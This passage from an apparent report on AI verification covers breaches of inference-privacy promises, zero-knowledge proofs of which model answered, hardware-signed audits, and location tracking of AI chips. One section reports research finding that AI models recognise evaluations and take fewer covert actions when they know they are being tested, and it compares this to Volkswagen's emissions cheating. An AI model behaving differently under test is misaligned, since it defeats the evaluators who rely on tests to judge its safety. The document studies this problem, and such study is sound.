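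According to MiniMax, a security system broke a privacy promise while working as intended. A company can keep a zero-retention promise only if every system that handles prompts complies with it, including systems whose builders may not know about the promise.

Resale makes this harder because a zero-retention setting binds only the company that receives the request. A request may pass through several companies before it reaches a model, and each can see the full prompt and answer.

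| Service | Basis of the promise | What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | Protected hardware | Attackers could read requests on a server in bypass mode | Planted secrets |
| NEAR AI | Protected hardware | An attacker ran code on a protected server | The company's own report |
| Venice | Protected hardware, for one tier | Its server could replace the key that protects answers | A volunteer researcher |
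| Fireworks AI | Contract | It kept Notion's data | Notion's disclosure |
| MiniMax | Policy | It saved and opened links from prompts | The company's reply to OpenRouter's report |

### Did attestation lower the risk?

The count of failures does not show whether private inference is safer. One of the three providers that OpenRouter removed apparently sold private inference. Chance could explain this, even though few providers sell it. If one provider in twenty did (an invented figure), three providers picked at random would include at least one of them about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³). Ordinary services may also have had more break-ins than anyone knows, since the three breached providers had not noticed theirs.

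The marketplace sellers are the clearest case of a failure that working attestation would have prevented. If a seller added logging to an attested server, the server's hash would change and the customer's app would refuse to send the prompt. This works only if the hash covers the settings that control logging, which it did not fully do in WhatsApp's first design. If it does, a dishonest operator has to defeat the hardware instead of just turning on logging, which raises C in the incentive condition from almost nothing to the cost of a serious attack.

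The benefit is smaller against intruders. Protected hardware can stop someone who has taken over the surrounding machine, as it should have at Phala. It does not stop someone who finds a flaw in the program that reads the prompts, and programs that run large models are complicated and change often. Adding protected hardware may therefore make a provider more trustworthy without making prompts much harder to steal.

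Attestation made the failures easier to diagnose, at least where the provider published its code. Miller could point to the lines in NEAR AI's settings where a password was missing, and teemoon could compare the attack with what teemoon had written months earlier. Fireworks' customers know what Notion disclosed but cannot examine the software that kept the data. Better diagnosis leads to repairs. It also raises p, because a provider that signs a record of its software leaves evidence that others can use against it.

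Moore's method could supply the missing comparison. Researchers could send the same number of planted secrets to private and ordinary services over the same period. If a service leaks each prompt with a small, constant probability r, the chance that n planted prompts reveal nothing is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The researchers would need about 3,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a service that leaks one prompt in a thousand. If thieves tried only a tenth of the secrets they stole, the researchers would need about 30,000. Both numbers are much smaller than Moore's two million. However, the test would have to run for months, because a break-in may last only days, and it would still miss thieves who never use what they read.

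Customers who cannot accept either kind of promise can run a model on their own computer. Bednar estimates that two suitable machines cost about $10,000 and last around two years, which comes to roughly $460 to $480 a month with electricity. A user would need to process more than half a billion tokens a month to match the prices of a cheap commercial service. A law firm with a few very sensitive cases might still pay the extra, but most people use far too little AI to justify the expense.

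## Proofs and signed test results for AI models, 2020 to 2026

Private inference protects what customers type, but it does not necessarily show them which model answered, or show a regulator how that model did on a safety test. In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and nearly 60 co-authors argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that existing regulations and industry norms were not enough to ensure responsible development. They called on developers to make claims that outsiders could check. Their recommendations included outside audits, rewards for people who report safety problems, better records of how developers build their systems, and security features in AI chips.

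Developers can now try two tools that hardly existed for language models in 2020. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model gave a particular answer, and protected hardware can sign a model's test score.

### What a proof of inference establishes

An auditor who has a model's weights can check an answer by running the model again. Most large commercial developers keep their weights secret, so their customers cannot do this. A zero-knowledge proof lets them check an answer without seeing the weights.

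1. The provider publishes the model's design, such as the number and size of its layers, and a commitment to its weights. Like a hash, the commitment stops the provider from changing the weights later, and it also hides them.
2. The customer sends a prompt and receives an answer.
3. The provider computes a proof for that prompt and answer.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the design, the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

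Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out exactly what a successful check establishes. Let A be the public design, x the prompt, y the answer and c the published commitment. In slightly simplified form, the statement is

there exist weights W such that Com(W) = c and A(W, x) = y

Com is the function that turns a model's weights into a commitment, c. In practice, nobody can find two sets of weights with the same commitment, so all answers that pass the check under c are consistent with the same weights.

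A provider could commit to an inferior model from the start, and every proof would still be valid. Customers therefore need other evidence that c belongs to the advertised model, such as a test result for the same commitment. The statement being proved also assumes that the customer knows the whole prompt, although providers usually add their own instructions. It does not cover what happens to the prompt afterwards, so a provider could sell the prompt after proving its answer. Gong and colleagues also found in July 2026 that a valid proof does not show that anyone did as much computation as a large model requires.

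*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls the remaining property computational integrity, meaning that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. This property doesn't guarantee that the program does what its users want.

### How a short proof covers billions of multiplications

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Checking a product is much easier than computing it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying the n × n matrices M and N gives K. Repeating the work takes about n³ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

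M(Nr) = Kr

This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, that is 50 million instead of 69 billion. If K is wrong and the checker picks each number at random from two billion possibilities, the chance of missing the error is at most one in two billion.

The customer does not have the matrices, so real systems use a related method called sumcheck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes it as one of three main building blocks. Sumcheck reduces a sum of 2ᵏ terms to k rounds, so a billion terms take 30 rounds. In each round the checker sends a random number, and the prover must reply with a short formula that fits its earlier replies. A prover who starts from a false total has only a tiny chance of ending with a value that matches the committed weights. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table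 fixed in advance.

To keep proofs fast, many provers use whole numbers that restart from zero at a large prime, as a car's odometer does after 999,999. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about two billion. Solberg warns that a false calculation could pass if a total went beyond this prime, and so had to prove a limit on the totals at every step. With those limits, the chance that a false proof passes is about 2⁻¹⁰³, or one in 10³¹.

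In the incentive condition, this makes C, the cost of defeating the tool, larger than any possible gain, and keeps it there without physical security. Copy protection and protected hardware never achieved that. A sensible cheat would look for something the statement does not cover rather than attack the mathematics.

### What proofs cost in 2026

For years, these proofs took far too long to be useful. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Xia and colleagues report 803 seconds for a 2,048-token prompt.

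Several groups announced much faster provers in 2026. In August, the start-up Attestable wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and added, "We solved it." noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares this claim with Attestable's technical post, in which the company calls the results "alpha" and reports a limit of 16,000 tokens on the text a model can work on. The company did not name the proof system in the post, so outsiders could not check its security.

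In November Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model, and could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's system, Sable, appeared the same month.

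| System | Model's parameters | Tokens per second | Size of a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Attestable, August 2026 | 31 billion | 53 | 5 to 8 MB | Yes, according to the company |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 110 | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | No |

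Xia and colleagues warn that such figures are not directly comparable, because developers use different hardware, security levels and input lengths, but proving has clearly become faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds, although it reaches that rate by working on 24 requests at once.

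Proving an answer still takes much more computing time than producing it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, and Solberg estimates that one for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

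The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers up to 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token the model produces. Solberg, whose system competes with it, adds that FlashProve does not check the random choices a model makes when it writes, and that a reply the provider has cut short would pass as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops. But each Sable proof leaks a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

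A provider can produce a proof after it has sent an answer, so it would only have to prove the answers an auditor selects. If the auditor picked one answer in a thousand at random, after all of them had been sent, proofs at 80 times the ordinary cost of an answer would add about 8 per cent to the computing bill. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its answers, 300 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching it. However, somebody has to keep the prompts until the audit is over. A provider that promises zero data retention cannot do this, so its customers would have to store their own prompts and send them again.

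### Proving a stand-in for the model

AI services normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of requests the chip is handling, so a model may answer the same prompt differently when demand changes. A proof needs one exact result, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

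The replacement is close to the original but not identical. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. On standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals. For FlashProve, the chosen token differed from the original's at 7 to 9 per cent of positions.

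Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that customers get their answers from the model a company actually serves, not from the stand-in. If the two give different answers, the company cannot prove the one it served, even though it has done nothing wrong. Song, an independent researcher with no stated connection to Anthropic, proposes that the company run its usual software, record the intermediate results and prove a random sample of the steps, with an allowance for rounding.

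When half the work is bad, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is too small for a provider to beat by trying again billions of times. But the default setting guarantees nothing when less than half is bad, and Song acknowledges that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, in every answer and still pass. Song defends this setting by arguing that common ways of cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, spoil nearly every step. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent would require more than six times as many checks. Song's prover is also slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

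### Test results signed by hardware

A developer may not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want to give the developer the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose to put both in a trusted execution environment that neither side can look into. (The start-up with the similar name is unrelated.)

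1. The developer and the auditor each check the protected machine's attestation, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test.
2. The machine runs the test and signs a report containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test.
3. The report goes into a public transparency log.
4. When customers use the model later, another protected machine checks that its hash matches the one in the report, and signs each answer to confirm this.

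Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's protected servers and used it to run 500 prompts from each of three tests on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the protected processor, $2.61 on an unprotected one and $0.12 on a graphics chip. At these prices, the protected test cost about 2.2 times as much as the unprotected processor and 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the graphics chip. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times once they can use graphics chips with protected areas.

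The protected machine had too little memory for the full model, so the team compressed it. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model on a graphics chip. The hardware can sign a statement that the compressed model was made from the full one, but the score applies only to the compressed model. The signature also depends on the hardware being secure, since anyone who extracts a processor's signing key could sign an invented score.

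A zero-knowledge proof could avoid that dependence on chips. Xia and colleagues describe zkLLMPoT, a system that proves that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs an auditor chooses. Proving the operations it covers took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) applies a similar idea to software whose source code is secret. An attestation gives customers only the hash of such a program, so Imamura adds two protected tools whose code is public. One builds the program from its source code and signs the hashes of the source code and the program. The other checks the same source code and signs the results. A customer can then use the hashes to link the running program to the check results without seeing the source code. The prototype used a scanner that looks for common security mistakes in Python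 programs.

The value of such a result depends on the check. A formal proof can establish that a program has a certain property under stated assumptions, while a tool that feeds the program random inputs shows only that nothing went wrong during that run.

Imamura also points out that a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, much as a crypto exchange can choose a good day for its proof of reserves. Suppose a weak model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test each time it is run. In 20 runs, it has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of passing at least once, and the certificate for that run will be genuine. Imamura advises customers to specify which audits they require. They would also need a record of every attempt, such as a public log that the developer must write to before each test starts.

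### A real score and a safe model

A signed certificate is evidence that the developer ran the test and that the model got the reported score. A buyer might also conclude that the model is safe to use, but that requires assuming that it behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test.

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software recognised a test from such clues as the speed, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had similar software.

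Volkswagen's laboratory readings were real, so a signed report of them would have been true. An attestation would not have exposed the fraud either, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. Researchers working with West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and confessed in September 2015, when American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The European Union has since added a road test.

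AI models can recognise tests too. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they realised they were being tested. Models have become much more capable since then, so they may have become better at recognising tests.

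Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, whereas a model can learn during training to cheat on its tests without anyone intending it, and perhaps without the developer knowing. Penalties are then a weak deterrent, because nobody has decided to cheat.

Even a model that behaves the same everywhere can pass a test and still fail in use. Suppose a model fails 0.6 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting through 500 prompts without a failure is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a perfect score does not comfortably rule out a failure rate that high. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would produce 6,000 failures daily. This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble what customers type.

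Proofs of inference can help evaluators confirm that customers get the same model the evaluators tested, which is one use Anthropic has in mind. This would expose a developer who submits a safer model for testing than the one it sells, but it would not reveal whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The nearest equivalent of the portable instruments is examining a sample of real conversations, which private inference is designed to prevent.

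### Inference software with a mathematical proof

In December 2026 Kang's group presented two attempts to prove mathematically what an attested program can do with a prompt.

Verity runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The group proved that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and is sent through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. This rules out a fault in which one customer's medical question stays in memory and affects the next customer's answer. Ordinary checks for memory errors would miss that fault because the program is allowed to read that memory.

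Bastion covers llama2.c, an existing program of only about 700 lines. Its proof shows that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and that it can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights that fit the layout of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. It covers only privacy and does not show that the program's answers are correct.

Both guarantees depend on assumptions outside the program. The hardware has to resist tampering by its operator, and the customer's app has to check the attestation. The proofs cover only behaviour included in the group's mathematical description of the system. Both programs are also tiny compared with the software that commercial services run, such as SGLang, which NEAR AI uses.

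Experts used to need months or years to write proofs like these, so few companies paid for them. AI has made them much cheaper. Claude helped to build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, Anthropic's team had the main security guarantees checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude used Lean to check the main theorems in thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. Dalal considered the result strong evidence but no substitute for a thorough peer review. Song, working independently, has published 28 files of such proofs.

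Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether it is the right theorem and whether it describes the program that runs. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and a working program, and that Anthropic does not promise that the three agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out. Gunton describes a similar problem with SP1 Hypercube, a system that proves that ordinary programs ran correctly. Specialists had formally verified some of its core parts, but reviewers later found gaps beyond the known limits of that work.

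If proofs had been easier to produce, they could still have prevented some of the failures in earlier cases. If The DAO's programmers had had to prove that nobody could withdraw the same share twice, they would have found the error. A proof about NEAR AI's proxy could have exposed the bug that let the intruder in. But proofs about code would not have stopped DigiNotar's intruder, who got past a weak password, or helped Phala, which left a server in a mode that switched its protection off. A proof that Volkswagen's software worked as its engineers intended would not have prevented the fraud either, because they intended it to cheat on emissions tests.

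## Chips that report on or restrict their users, 1993 to 2026

A developer who proves which model gave an answer wants outsiders to have the evidence, but a government that limits who may own AI chips needs evidence of things people want to hide, such as a dealer's shipment to a forbidden country. Some proposals would have the chip itself report on its user or enforce the limit. The US government tried this with telephones in 1993, and Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, tried it with graphics cards in 2021.

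### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency had designed the chip and kept its encryption method secret. The chip would protect calls from ordinary eavesdroppers but let the police listen if they had legal authority.

1. Two phones agreed on a new key for each call.
2. The chip encrypted that key with a second key, unique to the chip. It added its serial number and a checksum, then encrypted the whole package with a key that all Clipper chips shared.
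3. The chip sent the package at the start of the call. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt anything unless the checksum was right.
4. Police who intercepted the call could read the serial number and ask two government agencies for the chip's unique key. Each agency held half of it.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a made-up package had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. At 38 milliseconds per attempt, finding a package that passed took about 42 minutes on average. A caller who found one could use the government's strong encryption without giving the government access.

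By then Clipper was already failing for other reasons. Nobody had to buy it, and a free program called PGP offered encryption without giving the government a key. Foreign customers had no reason to want a phone that American agencies could tap. Clipper's encryption method was also secret, so independent experts could not examine it. By 1996 the government had given up on the chip.

Clipper suggests that buyers will avoid a chip that serves somebody else if they have an alternative. Buyers of AI chips have the same suspicions but fewer alternatives, because chips, unlike encryption software, can't be downloaded. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and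 shut down remotely. Nvidia denied it. Such suspicions give Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic makers such as Huawei.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers could hardly find a graphics card, because people were buying them to mine ether. Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a card that was supposed to recognise ether mining and run it at about half speed. The company said a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that operates the card) would stop anyone from removing the limit.

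Less than three weeks later, Nvidia published a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Its programmers had accidentally left in code meant for internal use. The handshake did not block the driver, because it was a genuine Nvidia product. Nvidia withdrew it, but miners already had copies.

From May 2021, Nvidia put a revised limiter in most of its new gaming cards. By August, mining software could recover about 70 per cent of a card's full mining speed, and by May 2022 it could recover all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter slowed miners to some degree for about 12 of the 16 months in which it mattered. That compares well with some game protection, but when the limiter failed, one free program unlocked every affected card.

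Owners of AI chips would have more money and more to gain from removing a similar limit. The limit would also have to distinguish permitted from forbidden calculations, although both consist mostly of multiplying matrices. The chip's maker would have to avoid ever signing the wrong update or losing control of its signing keys. In February 2022 thieves stole data from Nvidia, demanded that the company remove the mining limiter, and published certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software.

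### Locating a chip by timing

A chip that only reports its location does not need to detect what its owner is calculating. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips went after export.

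Estimates of the smuggling vary widely. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI counts in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Both estimates rely on guesses about how much smuggling went undetected.

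A timed version of remote attestation can show that a chip is not in China. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the answer takes.

If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time T, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ vT/2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it. Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Singapore. If it were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its answers to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds, so an answer within 10 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen.

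A slow answer proves much less, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay the answer from a chip that is where it should be. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest answer. The chip's signing time also matters, since each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. A careful regulator would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond answer then guarantees only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, which still excludes Shenzhen.

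The owner cannot make a distant chip look closer by forwarding the messages, because forwarding adds delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that timing is harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Somebody near the chip can imitate the radio signals that a GPS receiver relies on.

Unlike the PC security chip, a location check has to withstand attacks by the machine's owner. The method assumes that the chip's key stays in the chip. If the owner can extract it, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign the answers while the chip works in Shenzhen. TEE.fail reports extracting such keys from main processors, not AI chips, but a smuggler with a stolen chip can keep trying for as long as necessary.

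### What CSET's researchers found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares ways to locate exported chips. It covers inspections in person, by video and by post, inventory software, and automatic methods such as GPS and timing checks. In their view, a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and timing checks currently meet all four criteria.

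The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. A timing system needs a few servers and some software, whereas each inspection requires someone to travel to the site. IAPS had earlier estimated that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. By comparison, AI Frontiers mentions one chip shipment arranged in Shenzhen that was worth more than $100 million.

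Timing still has serious limits. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Even that accuracy requires a nearby server, since a signal travels 20 miles of fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond. The same article reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

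In the incentive condition, timing checks mainly raise p, but they also raise C somewhat because a smuggler has to find a way around them. Feldgoise thinks this added burden could deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The loss from being caught depends on whom investigators can reach. A server manufacturer with a large American business has a lot to lose, while a shell company set up for one shipment can close before anyone notices that its chips have stopped responding.

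Chips that stay where they are supposed to be can also help the wrong people. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar separates checks on a chip's location from checks on who uses it and for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check based on timing would give the same result in both cases.

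Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A location check would miss the remote use. In November 2026 the US government restricted remote use by requiring overseas data centres to have a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). Enforcing that rule requires contracts, identity checks and investigators to establish who the customers are.

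### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that version would require exporters to add security mechanisms to advanced AI chips and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years.

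The bill leaves the method open. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism and lists several that would qualify, including timing checks and periodic visits to the buyer's site. Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the department accepted inventory software alone, exporters could comply with a method that CSET's researchers consider insecure.

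Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" visits need not be a surprise. An owner who knows the date could bring chips back for the day, as a crypto exchange can borrow coins before a proof of reserves. An unannounced visit can take little work. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, an inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one missing.

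In 2025, Nvidia opposed remote controls in its chips under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, replies that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch, so a company could still add one voluntarily.

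The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

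On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software lets customers show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses data from the servers as well as signal delays. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

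Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or which chip models it covers. The software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. Smugglers would not install the software, so it helps mainly by letting honest customers clear themselves, which allows investigators to concentrate on buyers whose chips do not report.

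The wider case for hardware controls also includes making it easier for honest buyers to prove that they follow the rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that accurate location reports could reduce the burden of compliance and allow better-targeted export controls. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* illustrates the alternative, which is broader restrictions. United States restrictions covered China and a few other countries in 2022, but in January 2025 the government extended them to all but 18 countries, partly because of smuggling. The Trump administration dropped the January rule that May, but a government that cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers will be tempted to restrict them all again.

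### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers want chips that measure or limit what their owners do. A licensed chip would work only while it held a valid permit signed by a regulator or the manufacturer. The permit would set an allowance, such as a number of calculations. The chip would count down as it worked and stop at zero until it received a new permit.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways to build the counter.

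- James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks the permit and can stop part of the chip. An attacker would have to defeat a large number of them. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. But the blocks have no protective enclosure.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Engineers can protect one enclosure more easily, but an attacker also has only one to defeat. Nobody has yet measured how much it would slow the chip.
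- Existing chips already count their calculations to help programmers find faults. Regulators could use those counters cheaply, but the chip's firmware can get at them, so a hostile owner could interfere.

Petrie developed the guarantee processor with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who call the approach "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". It is flexible because the rules are software, which the parties could update as they learn more about the risks. The processor could confirm that a training run stayed within an agreed limit without revealing the model or the data. Ammann and Dalrymple see this as a way for rival states to make each other commitments that they could not otherwise believe. The *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* paper adds that chips could limit how many other chips they connect to, since training a large model takes thousands working together.

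Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips could make training a large model impractical, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. If a group of chips could send only 100 megabytes per second to other groups, one full exchange of the model would take over two hours. An ordinary training run might need 100,000 exchanges, which would take about 25 years. The same link could carry thousands of written answers per second, so the limit would hardly affect chatbots. But programmers are finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, and Ansari lists these methods among the main threats to controls on computing power.

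Whoever signs the permits could also withhold them. A hospital or an army that relied on licensed chips would have to trust the signer not to use that power in an unrelated dispute, and to keep the signing key safe. China's complaint about the H20 concerned this kind of power, although nobody has shown that the chip has such a feature.

### Checking an agreement between rival states

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but would not want to reveal its own models or military work. If the proof came from the chips, both would have to trust every chip the agreement covered.

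That trust would be hard to establish. Nobody can inspect every one of a chip's 80 billion transistors, and a factory could alter a sound design. Governments also remember Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 of them. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and read many of its customers' messages. A state that owns a chip is also a greater threat to the chip's security than a smuggler is, because its laboratories can open the chip and study its circuits for years.

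The chips would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to deploy enough of them. Work that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034, when millions of older chips would still be in use. Meanwhile, other countries are building their own chip factories, so the few companies that could impose a common design are losing that ability.

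Other designs leave the chips alone and monitor the cables between them.

1. Each side declares its data centres, and the other installs taps that record the traffic between groups of chips.
2. The host keeps a record of which programs it ran on which data, and hands over hashes so that it cannot change the record later.
3. After the work is finished, the inspectors choose parts of the record at random.
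4. A small group of computers that both sides have examined repeats those parts. If the results match the traffic from the taps, the record was true for that sample.

The host could keep the test computers in its own building and release only the result, "match" or "no match". In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described a related scheme for training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model, and inspectors would repeat the calculations between two fingerprints.

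| | Chips that both sides trust | Taps, sampling and recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides have to trust | Every monitored chip | The taps and a few test computers |
| Works with chips already installed | Mostly not | Yes |
| What the host has to allow | Special chips in its data centres | Foreign equipment on its cables, and inspectors |
| A likely way to cheat | Alter the chips, or use old ones | Send data around the taps, or hide work in what looks like rounding |

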